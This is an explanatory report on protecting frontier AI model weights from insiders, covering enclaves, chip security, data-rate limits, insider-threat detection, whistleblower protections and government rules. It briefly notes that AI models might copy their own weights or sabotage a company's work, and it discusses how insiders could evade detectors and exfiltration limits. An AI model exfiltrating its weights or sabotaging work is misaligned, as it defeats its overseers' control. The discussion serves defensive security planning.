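2. She writes her program on the wider SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet. The network can join offices to data centres, but each link needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.
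3. The company tests and signs the program, then sends it into the enclave. She can't type commands there or change the program as it runs, because the draft bans interactive coding inside enclaves.
4. The program runs on chips next to the weights. The whole enclave is in one building, and its racks block the radio signals that computers give off, which a spy could otherwise record and analyse.
5. The results leave through a link whose hardware limits how much data can pass per second. If she needs more data than the link allows, staff have to carry it out on an encrypted drive.

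AI models that design and run their own experiments do so outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges. This matters because, according to the draft, such a lab would leave much of its research to AI, and people could not review all the code the AI wrote.

The protected rooms are windowless wherever safety codes allow, with soundproofing, radio shielding and alarms. Their mantraps require another proof of identity besides a badge, which would make it harder for someone to use a colleague's badge, as happened with Ding's at Google. The rule that two SenL-5 holders must always be present stops a technician from working on a machine alone, but it does not prevent two holders from colluding.

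The encrypted drives are a weak point because the limit on the link does not apply to them. A company would need two people to handle each drive and someone else to hold its key.

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They let the company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the protected rooms, but ask whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The person who certifies the rooms is also an insider, so an outside inspection would be safer.

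### What current chips can't yet do

Confidential computing would let a company run its model on machines whose administrators it does not trust. In the design Thiergart and colleagues want, the manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each AI chip. When the chip starts, it records which firmware it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. The weights' owner checks the signature before sending anything. The chip then blocks the host computer from reaching part of the chip's memory, decrypts the weights there, and encrypts all traffic with other chips. It re-encrypts any data before the host can read it.

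Under this design, a cloud administrator with full control of the host would see only encrypted data. The design does not protect against an employee who can get harmful code signed or who has permission to take a decrypted copy.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a secure area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in that processor could expose weights on the AI chip. Nvidia's security claims also exclude physical attacks.

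Another gap is that operations approved individually could leak the weights if run in the wrong order. For example, one useful operation might copy a block of memory, and another might send results to the host. Current chips can't prevent such combinations. *Ascend-CC*, a research design from 2024, has the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, and it does not rely on the main processor being secure. A company could instead merge many small operations into a few large ones and check each of those for leaks. It would not need the chipmaker's help, but its engineers might have much more complicated code to maintain.

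Chip security features take years to develop, and designers have to build them in before a design goes to the factory. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it lists the availability of suitable chips by then as an open question. Until those chips are available, the enclave's locked rooms and two-person rule have to provide some of the protection that the draft assigns to the chips.

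### How long it takes to copy a model

Model weights are large, so limiting outgoing data makes them harder to steal. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second could move it in about 27 minutes. At one megabit a second, the same copy would take about 185 days.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
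|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Weights compressed to half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| Four billion tokens of the model's answers | 16 gigabytes | 13 seconds | 21 minutes | 36 hours |
| A short description of a research method | 10 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | 0.08 seconds |

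At the slowest rate, a thief would have to use the entire link for six months without being noticed. If the computing needed to train an equal model falls sixfold a year, the stolen copy would save about 60% less in training costs by the time the thief had all of it. The limit works against anyone who sends the weights out over the network, including colluding employees and administrators who hold every key, as long as they can't change the hardware that enforces it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat it as the last line of defence, which should hold even if every alarm fails.

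A careful company would calculate the limit for a compressed copy, which may work nearly as well as the original and takes a quarter of the time to steal. It would also have to count the enclaves that hold the same model. If there are three, accomplices could take a third of the file from each and finish in 62 days instead of 185. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a rate, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attackers a company expects.

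The limit on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate work. One megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens of text, which could support much internal research. A public service that sent out ten million tokens a second would need 320 megabits a second, and at that rate an insider could send out the uncompressed weights in 14 hours. The limit therefore works much better for a model that a company keeps for its own research than for one with millions of customers. Companies can save some bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a weaker model carry it out.

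Even a strict limit does little against distillation, because in a day and a half an insider could take the four billion tokens needed to distil a model like R1. Anyone who can use a model can also misuse it without copying anything. In 2026 a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for roughly two weeks, but nobody took any weights.

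A bandwidth limit doesn't protect a short algorithmic insight. The description in the table would pass through the slowest link in less than a tenth of a second, and someone who has memorised the idea doesn't need the link. Encryption and escorts don't stop that person either, so the company has to rely on compartmentalisation, as RAND's insight security levels do.

### What AI companies say they protect against

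Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such controls at an AI company. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It had added more than 100 security controls, including two-person control over the weights and a preliminary limit on outgoing data.

Those safeguards covered "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Skill doesn't affect the classification, so even an expert hacker counts as basic without such access. Under a literal reading, the standard also doesn't cover a cloud provider's administrators if they can reach the machines that run the model.

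Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025. Until 14 May, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic therefore did not claim it could defend against the people who could most easily steal the weights. Two-person control still applies to many of them, but Anthropic does not claim it is enough.

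| | May 2025 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated insiders | Out of scope | Still out of scope |
| Limits on outgoing data | Preliminary | One of ten controls that Anthropic lists for weights |
| Privileged cloud accounts | Sessions time out | Staff must log in again every hour, from approved locations |
| Networks cut off from the internet | Possibly necessary one day | Prototypes built; isolated systems for running models planned soon |
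| Security of its own data centres | Not among the main measures | New goals for physical security and for the machines |

According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders or from states with previously unknown attack methods. The public version omits caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely any of the ten works.

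Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry. Once AI can replace a company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 and controls that would stop even the most privileged insiders, up to the chief executive, from causing catastrophic harm. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because a developer that slowed down for safety might lose ground to less careful rivals. It promises to follow some of them only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

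Anthropic says in its safety roadmap that AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. That would be several months before 1 July 2027, its target date for completing a broad programme of security improvements, though it expects to have met most of its goals by the time such AI arrives.

Other companies had promised less as of 2025, when Nevo reviewed their public commitments in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 does not cover insiders. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their protections since then, or may already have been doing more than they promised in public.

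### The cost to research

Some of these controls slow work very little. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures and extra reviews for changes to its most sensitive code, and uses Claude to help review routine changes. It said in 2025 that this did not significantly slow its engineers. Two-person control takes more time, but mainly for the few people who need the weights. An engineer who asked for access twice a day and waited ten minutes each time would lose about an hour and 40 minutes a week.

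A full weight enclave is much more disruptive. Researchers often learn by changing a line of code, looking at the result and changing it again. The ban on interactive coding prevents this wherever they need direct access to the weights. Taken literally, the rules for the protected rooms would also require every researcher on the SL5 network to have either SenL-5 vetting or a constant escort.

Training across several sites is harder still. Machines that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights, and a full set can be as large as the model. For a model with one trillion parameters, one exchange could take half a year over a link of one megabit a second. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff might carry the corrections between sites on drives once a day, but acknowledge that such training may prove impossible.

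In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would reduce productivity, though it had done little work on physical security to match. Its roadmap gives no figures for the lost productivity, but its plan to isolate some of the systems that run finished models suggests that it thinks isolating them is manageable. Nevo also recommends starting with small secure sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Nevo expects that companies won't build them without government support.

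As a rough calculation, suppose the stricter controls slow a company's research by 10%, or about five weeks a year, and a theft would move a rival forward by four to ten months, roughly the gap between closed and open-weight models. The controls would then protect the company's lead on balance only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 12 to 30 percentage points. A company that thought theft unlikely would reject them, but one that expected a determined attack by a state might accept them.

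That calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. Nevo points out that AI companies bear only a fraction of the damage when someone steals or tampers with their models, and that a company that pays for strong security on its own falls behind its rivals. Terrorists or a hostile state might use a stolen model without harming its developer, so security that makes sense for the company may be far too weak for the public. Nevo therefore wants governments and companies to develop the strictest measures now, without necessarily using them yet. Companies could then keep working at nearly full speed and move a model into an enclave when its abilities justify slower work.

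## Detecting and responding to insider activity

A limit on data transfers that makes stealing the weights take six months protects them only if someone notices the theft in that time. Google held the records of Linwei Ding's uploads for a long time before anyone searched them. A company therefore needs staff assigned to review such records and a procedure for acting on what they find.

### Combining the records in one team

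Much of the practical guidance comes from CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insiders since 2001. In the seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) list 40 kinds of record that a team can draw on, from firewall logs to corporate credit card statements. At a data centre, the main ones might contain clues like these:

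| Record | Possible clue | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | An engineer reads files outside the job | A colleague asked for help |
| Door records | A technician visits at night with no repair scheduled | Two people swapped shifts |
| Personnel records | An administrator has just resigned | Most people who resign take nothing |
| Travel reports | A card payment abroad matches no reported trip | The employee forgot the form |
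| Colleagues' reports | Someone keeps asking about a secret project | Curiosity, or a feud with the person reporting it |

The case of the engineer charged with planting a recorder at OpenAI shows why one team should see different kinds of evidence together. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them would probably meet Saudi ministers. He was also often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for a new AI company in the kingdom. A Saudi employee might have harmless reasons for the searches and the contact. They look more serious alongside surveillance footage in the charging document, which shows a man the document identifies as the engineer looking behind the television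 where the recorder had been.

In January 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published advice on who should be on an insider threat management team. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* lists insider threat analysts, lawyers, and staff from personnel, information security, physical security and operations. The team can also call on outsiders such as the police or mental health professionals.

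A large insider threat team could easily leak. Gardner and colleagues suggest that every department supply data, but that only a small core group combine and analyse it. Each department would name a trusted contact, who would pass a background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. Gardner and colleagues also found that programmes work best when they report directly to the head of the organisation. Programmes inside the IT department tended to concentrate on software tools, and those inside the personnel department on managing people.

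### From an alarm to a referral

Suppose a rack door opens at 3.10 a.m. in a hall that holds an unreleased model. Nobody has scheduled a repair, and the machine inside loses contact with one of its drives. The door system alerts the insider threat team.

An analyst first looks for an ordinary explanation. At this stage the screen shows a badge number but no name, so the analyst can't be swayed by knowing the technician. The fault queue shows that the drive had been failing since 2.50, which would explain the visit, but the old drive is not in the locked bin for destruction. The analyst asks for the whole night shift's door records. Gardner and colleagues recommend such broad requests because they hide the subject's identity from the person who supplies the data.

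The missing drive justifies a closer review, so the analyst takes the case to the core group. A lawyer decides which records the group may examine and for which dates. The personnel officer answers specific questions, such as whether the technician has resigned, and keeps the rest of the file private. One member's job is to look for evidence that the technician is innocent.

The group decides to suspend the technician's access because the drive could leave the building when the night shift ends at seven. Staff first copy any logs and video that the systems might overwrite, because the suspension will warn the technician. They then disable the badge and every login at the same time. A telecommunications company in CERT's files failed to cut off access completely. It caught a help desk technician with hacking tools, demoted him and banned him from the internet at work, but he got online through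 an expired customer account and threatened a colleague who was helping the investigation.

Suspension can hurt an innocent person, so it should be on full pay and lapse after a few days unless a senior manager renews it. The site manager tells colleagues only that the technician is away. If the technician works for a subcontractor, the site can withdraw their badge, but the contract has to specify who pays their wages.

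The team now preserves the evidence. It computes a digital fingerprint of each copied file so that any later change can be detected, and records everyone who handles the copies. It stores them where neither the technician nor the team's own analysts can edit them. It also takes custody of the technician's work devices. Google instead relied on Ding's word that he had deleted everything, which would have destroyed evidence even if it were true.

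Finally, the company's lawyer and a senior executive decide whether to call the authorities. A stolen drive is a matter for the police, while signs that a foreign intelligence service is involved should go to the FBI, preferably before anyone confronts the suspect. The company should write its referral criteria before it has a suspect, so that it treats a popular engineer and an unpopular one alike. CISA's *Insider Threat 101 Fact Sheet* (2024) calls for a response that is standardised, repeatable and consistently applied.

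Most such alerts will end less dramatically. If a guard finds the drive in the wrong bin, the team restores the technician's access that day and tells everyone who knew about the inquiry that the technician did nothing wrong. Some may remain suspicious anyway. Gardner and colleagues warn that nobody can fully retract an allegation, which is the best reason to tell very few people about it.

### Warning signs in CERT's cases

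CERT has collected over 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. The most common source of stress in these cases was dismissal (375 incidents), followed by resignation (245). New financial problems appeared in only 33. Disgruntlement appeared in 57, and suspicious foreign travel in 55. Insiders took data by email in 141 incidents and on removable media in 90. They also used paper in 80 and word of mouth in 42, and file-monitoring software would mostly miss these last two methods.

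In his last four months at work, a research chemist who had accepted a job at another company opened more than 15,000 PDF files and 20,000 abstracts on his employer's servers. He downloaded 15 times as much as the next heaviest user, and the material had nothing to do with his research. His employer noticed only after he resigned.

When an employee with access to trade secrets resigns, Gardner and colleagues recommend checking their activity for the 30 days before and after the resignation. That check would have caught the last of the chemist's four months of downloads and what Ding did in December 2023, but not Ding's year of uploads, which had ended seven months earlier. For people who had access to weights or secret methods, a company should search much further back.

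In another case, an employee switched off her antivirus software, installed malware, broke into her supervisor's computer and planted destructive code on an important server. Her employer saw some of these events but considered each too minor to investigate.

CERT's figures describe insiders who were caught and taken to court, so they probably underrepresent trained spies. Finance companies were the victims in 28% of the incidents, and information technology companies in only 6.5%. The collection also has no comparison group of loyal employees. Dismissal is common among known offenders, but nobody can calculate how much it raises the risk without knowing how many dismissed employees committed no offence.

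Researchers are still working out which signs to look for. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that does research for the US government, is testing measures of how much people worry about money, because two engineers may owe the same amount but only one may be desperate enough to accept a bribe.

### Five disloyal people among 5,000

Even a good test for disloyalty will mostly flag loyal people. Suppose an organisation has 5,000 staff, of whom five are disloyal, and a test flags 90% of the disloyal and 5% of the loyal. On average, it will flag 4.5 disloyal people (5 × 0.9) and about 250 loyal ones (4,995 × 0.05), so under 2% of the people it flags are disloyal. If each investigation takes two hours, the team will spend over 500 hours to find four or five disloyal people.

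Making the test more sensitive barely helps. If it caught all five disloyal people, they would still be under 2% of those flagged. For half of the flagged people to be disloyal, the test would have to flag fewer than one loyal person in a thousand.

A second sign helps far more if it is independent of the first. The table is based on the assumptions that each new test is as accurate as the first and that the team applies it only to people flagged by every earlier test.

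| Tests failed | Disloyal people | Loyal people | Share who are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% |
| Two | 4.1 | 12.5 | 24% |
| Three | 3.6 | 0.6 | 85% |

In practice, warning signs are rarely independent. An engineer rushing to finish a training run may work at night, download a lot of data and quarrel with colleagues, all for the same reason, so the team learns little more from three alarms than from one. The team should prefer signs with different causes, such as an unexplained download and an undisclosed payment. Requiring more signs also means missing some insiders, since only 3.6 of the five disloyal people fail all three tests.

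The team can also test fewer people. Suppose two of the five disloyal employees are among the 50 people who can reach the weights. Applied to that group alone, the first test would flag 1.8 disloyal people and 2.4 loyal ones, so 43% of those flagged would be disloyal. This supports the approach in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which increases monitoring with the sensitivity of the job.

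A single indicator should therefore lead only to checks that would do an innocent person little harm, such as comparing a door record with the repair schedule. It should not be enough to suspend someone or tell their manager. A single act can justify a stronger response if it has almost no innocent explanation, such as carrying an unencrypted copy of the weights out of the building.

How much evidence to require before reporting someone also depends on how the harm from an undetected insider compares with the harm from a false accusation. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models this tradeoff for honeypots, which are decoys that employees have no legitimate reason to open. With a fixed number of decoys, a company that waits for more suspicious acts before reporting someone will accuse fewer innocent people but miss more insiders. If it adds decoys or watches for longer to catch those insiders,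 the reduction in false accusations can disappear.

### Automated detection and its invented employees

No team can read every log, so software has to pick out the events to review. *Chimera* (2025) explains that companies rarely share real logs for research because labelling them is expensive and sharing them would compromise employees' privacy. Most researchers therefore test their detectors on synthetic data, especially a dataset that CERT publishes separately from its case files. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that this dataset has little variety in behaviour and none of the chat threads or code reviews that fill a modern company's records.

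Results on such data can look impressive. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports cutting false alarms on CERT's dataset from about 80 a day to six. The employees in that dataset are invented, although the paper describes the data as coming from a real enterprise. In *RedChronos* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues matched or beat earlier detectors on two versions of the same dataset. Some of the team work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, but the results they highlight come from CERT's data.

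Small tests can also make insiders seem more common than they are. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) gave language models 385 artificial log messages, of which four, or about 1%, showed an insider threat. That is about ten times the share of disloyal people in the example of 5,000 staff.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured how many attacks a detector finds before it exceeds a daily limit on false alarms. The experiments used a simulated cloud provider with 200 employees and about 415,000 logged events a day, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The attacks included theft of model weights, employees' misuse of emergency privileges, and break-ins by outsiders.

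The better detectors combine weak signals about the same person or machine. Each has a risk score r between 0 and 1, and each new signal has a weight w, which is lower if that alarm goes off often. The software updates the score like this:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

A person with no recorded risk who triggers a signal of weight 0.5 gets a risk score of 0.5. A second such signal soon afterwards raises the score to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. The best versions of this scoring system also pass part of the risk to linked accounts and machines.

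| Detector | Share of attacks found | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, no limit on alarms | 73% | 4,640 |
| Fixed patterns, limited | 1% | Up to 100 |
| Combined signals | 49% | Up to 10 |
| Combined signals across linked accounts, with tuned rules | 65% | Up to 1 |

The score halves every six hours, so it is better at detecting a fast attack than a patient insider. If the second signal in the example came six hours after the first, the score would reach only 0.625 and nobody would get an alert. Detecting copying spread over a year, as Ding's was, would require a detector that keeps earlier signals in the score for much longer.

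Canale also had language models review the alerts. They removed 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks they reviewed. A safer design sent the riskiest alerts straight to human analysts and let Google's Gemini 4 close only some of the others. It found 61% of the attacks, with about six false alarms a day, but only 17% of attacks of kinds that the designers had not used for tuning.

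Canale describes the simulation's positive results as best cases because every system in it keeps complete logs. On real login records, the detectors found the activity of a team of test attackers only once without exceeding the false-alarm limit. In the simulation, recall within that limit halved when the company grew tenfold. An AI company should therefore test its detector on its own sites, with staff playing the insider, before relying on it.

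Detectors can also get worse with use. Analysts who are tired of a false alarm often write an exception for whatever caused it, such as the nightly backup. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate in detection rule sets and tend to stay there. An exception for backups would help an insider who runs them, so each exception needs an owner and an expiry date.

### Whether fair treatment lowers the risk

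Most insiders in CERT's research began as loyal employees and turned against their employer after trouble at work or at home. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend that managers treat people fairly, recognise good work and offer confidential help with personal problems. For example, an engineer with gambling debts has less reason to accept a bribe if the company offers help.

The evidence that supporting employees reduces insider misuse is suggestive but thin. For Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), CERT surveyed organisations that run insider threat programmes, with 36 questions on how well employees felt the organisation supported them and 22 on how often employees misused computers. Organisations with more support reported less misuse, a statistically significant relationship, but only 23 of about 90 organisations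 replied. The survey also can't show whether support reduces misuse, since organisations may become less supportive when their staff behave badly.

CERT researchers also rated three insiders' attitudes from public accounts of their cases. They judged that all three felt unsupported by their organisations, two were disengaged from their work, and only one got on badly with colleagues. Three cases are very weak evidence, and knowing how each case ended may have influenced the ratings. SEI CERT Division's *Our Research* still lists proving that positive incentives work as a future aim.

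Claims about whole programmes need similar caution. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* covers an industry survey in which organisations with a formal programme avoided an average of seven incidents a year, saving about $8.2 million. But nobody can observe an avoided incident, and organisations that pay for a programme probably differ from others in other ways too. Treating staff fairly is still worth trying because it costs little and helps to keep good engineers without accusing anyone.

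The response to an alert can also include support for the employee. CISA's *Managing Insider Threats* describes the aim as preventing harm and protecting people, so a review that uncovers a family crisis might end with paid leave and temporarily reduced access.

### Privacy and distrust

Monitoring can damage the cooperation it depends on. Gardner and colleagues warn that staff who think the insider threat team is trying to catch them out may hide what they do and stop reporting colleagues' worrying behaviour. In a survey by another Carnegie Mellon institute, people who manage insider risk were significantly concerned that controls might infringe employees' rights, reduce productivity, undermine trust and drive good staff away. Driving staff away would hurt an AI company quickly, since its researchers can easily find work elsewhere.

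The insider threat team can also abuse its access. A manager might use the monitoring records to judge how hard someone works, or an analyst might hide a friend's misconduct. The company can reduce both risks by logging every search the team makes and having an auditor from outside the team review the log. It can tell staff which systems it monitors and how long it keeps the records, without revealing what sets off an alarm.

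European data protection law makes some of these limits compulsory. A company with staff in the EU may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and employees can ask it to correct mistakes in that data. Answering a correction request could alert a suspect to an inquiry, so the company needs legal advice on what it may withhold and for how long.

### Telling a protected report from a leak

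An employee preparing to report wrongdoing can look a lot like a spy. Both may read documents outside their usual work, save copies, complain about management and contact outsiders. A detector can't distinguish them by those actions alone, and employees who expect it to flag them may not report a real danger.

Five people told AsiaOne that OpenAI staff had warned top executives and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Staff complained, for example, that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many unrelated projects. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. If the complaints were accurate, these employees were reporting weaknesses that an insider threat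 team is meant to find.

OpenAI's dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in April 2024, shows how hard it can be to separate reporting a security concern from leaking. He says he gave board members a memo about weak protection against foreign spies and received a formal warning for it. By his account, OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking because he had shown a planning document to three outside researchers. OpenAI says the concerns he raised, including to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI both received the complaint and judged the alleged leak.

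Whether American law protects a disclosure depends mainly on who receives the information and why. Federal trade secret law protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity does not cover telling a journalist. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the Act to the authorities or to managers. The Act requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, so a report that a company ignores its own rules would probably be protected.

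A programme could apply these distinctions as follows:

| What the employee does | How the programme should respond |
|---|---|
| Tells the board that one administrator can copy the weights alone | Treat it as a report and open no inquiry into the employee |
| Gives the state's attorney general a confidential memo with technical details | Have a lawyer outside the team check whether the law protects it, and assume meanwhile that it does |
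| Sends the same memo to a journalist | Treat it as a possible leak, but still investigate the complaint |
| Copies thousands of unrelated files as "evidence" | Protect the report, and look into the copying separately |
| Gives the weights to an outsider | Treat it as exfiltration, whatever the motive |

People outside the insider threat team should run the reporting channel, and the team should not be able to see who uses it. If monitoring software flags a message sent to a regulator, the alert should go to an independent lawyer first. That lawyer should also check whether the subject of any new inquiry has recently made a complaint. Nobody criticised in a complaint should decide whether to suspend the person who made it.

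Acting on reports also prevents leaks. In one of CERT's cases, a systems administrator told managers about a security flaw in their email service, and they did nothing. He resigned, and six months later he described the flaw to 5,600 customers through an account that the company had forgotten to close and he had no right to use. The messages crashed the company's servers, and it soon went out of business. California's Act requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which makes reports harder to ignore.

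However, the Act protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably not cover a subcontractor's technician who notices that a rack of unencrypted drives has no lock. Other laws may protect the technician, depending on the state and on whether the missing lock breaks any law. A developer can close the gap by opening its own reporting channel to everyone who works at the site and contractually forbidding its suppliers to punish anyone who uses it.

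## What governments require and offer

In the United States, cleared contractors have the clearest legal duty to run an insider threat programme. Newer AI laws require developers to secure their models but mostly let them choose how. Governments also offer companies optional help, such as warnings about foreign spies and checks on staff.

### Rules that bind AI companies

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires about insiders |
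|---|---|---|
| US rules for cleared contractors | Companies that handle classified information | A programme to gather and report signs of insider threats |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | Suppliers of AI to the Defense Department, through their contracts | A security framework that covers insider threats |
| California's SB 53 | The largest frontier developers | A published plan to protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company |
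| New York's RAISE Act | The largest frontier developers, from 2027 | Much the same as California's law |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer the most capable models in the EU | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |

A cleared contractor must "gather, integrate, and report relevant and available information" that points to an insider threat. It must also report possible espionage or sabotage at any of its sites to the FBI in writing. An AI developer that takes on classified work must follow these rules, but it could satisfy its inspectors while doing little to monitor who copies the unclassified weights of its best commercial model.

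The defence authorisation act is more directly relevant because it deals with the security of AI itself. It directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys, covering insider threats, theft, tampering and compromised supplies. The framework applies to companies through procurement contracts, so it does not bind developers that sell nothing to the department.

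California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which also protects some whistleblowers, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations. Their published plans must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

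The Act sets no minimum standard of protection. A developer has to describe its approach and follow it, so it could probably comply while admitting, as Anthropic does, that it can't yet stop sophisticated insiders. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If an administrator copied an unreleased model for a foreign intelligence service, which then used it to translate phone calls, the company would probably not have to tell the state.

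New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The biggest practical difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

The EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models that pose "systemic risk" and for their physical infrastructure. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A technician alone with the machines is a threat to that infrastructure, so protection that ignored insiders would hardly be adequate. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives a large developer a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million.

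### The European code of practice

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their legal duties, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Its security chapter has the most detailed public rules on insiders at AI companies. Signatories must say which attackers their security should stop, and must include insiders. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights, or might reasonably get it, and on those who could reach the systems that control that access. These checks would cover a cloud company's administrators. A hardware technician who handles only encrypted drives is a borderline case.

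The code also treats AI models as possible insiders. Signatories must take measures, such as running models in confined environments, to guard against models copying their own weights elsewhere or sabotaging the company's work. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to adopt this approach in their own programmes.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But it is hard to judge which of two models is more capable when one is better at programming and the other at biology, and the company making the comparison saves money if it judges its own model less capable.

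The code lets signatories decide how capable an insider they have to stop. That may be why Anthropic could sign it even though its own security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders.

### Sharing unreleased models with the US government

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing models with advanced hacking skills. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify. Developers that join can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

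The order mentions insiders once, in the conditions for that access, under which the government must follow "insider-risk" requirements along with rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The clause therefore protects a company's model from the government's staff but not from the company's own. It is still useful, because analysts and contractors at an agency that tests an unreleased model could leak what they learn about it.

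The order also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA had a key role in the testing programme by late August, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

### What NSPM-11 offers

Three days after the executive order, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), which mainly concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. One paragraph deals with protecting the companies that build AI. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies through the NSA's AI Security Center.

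The memorandum lists six kinds of help. The examples in this table illustrate how an AI data centre might use each one.

| Help | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | A warning that spies are approaching cooling engineers in one region |
| Joint red-team exercises | Friendly attackers look for a way to get an unreleased model's weights out |
| Personnel vetting | An agency searches its files for the names of people about to become weight custodians |
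| Joint security research | Work on chips that resist physical tampering |
| Data centre security | Advice on alarms, shielding and the design of protected rooms |
| Technical support like that for defence contractors | Blocking connections to websites that the NSA knows to be malicious |

Government vetting would fill the largest gap, because private employers cannot lawfully search intelligence files. Threat intelligence could be nearly as useful, but someone at the company needs a security clearance to receive the classified details. Without that clearance, the company might be told only what it already knows, that foreign actors are interested in its staff.

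This paragraph of the memorandum gives both companies and agencies a lot of freedom. Companies can refuse, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes. Agencies must develop partnerships, but the memorandum says only that these "may include" the six kinds of help. A company that wanted vetting but received only a monthly briefing couldn't sue, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights. California's law on background reports still applies, since agencies have to act within existing law.

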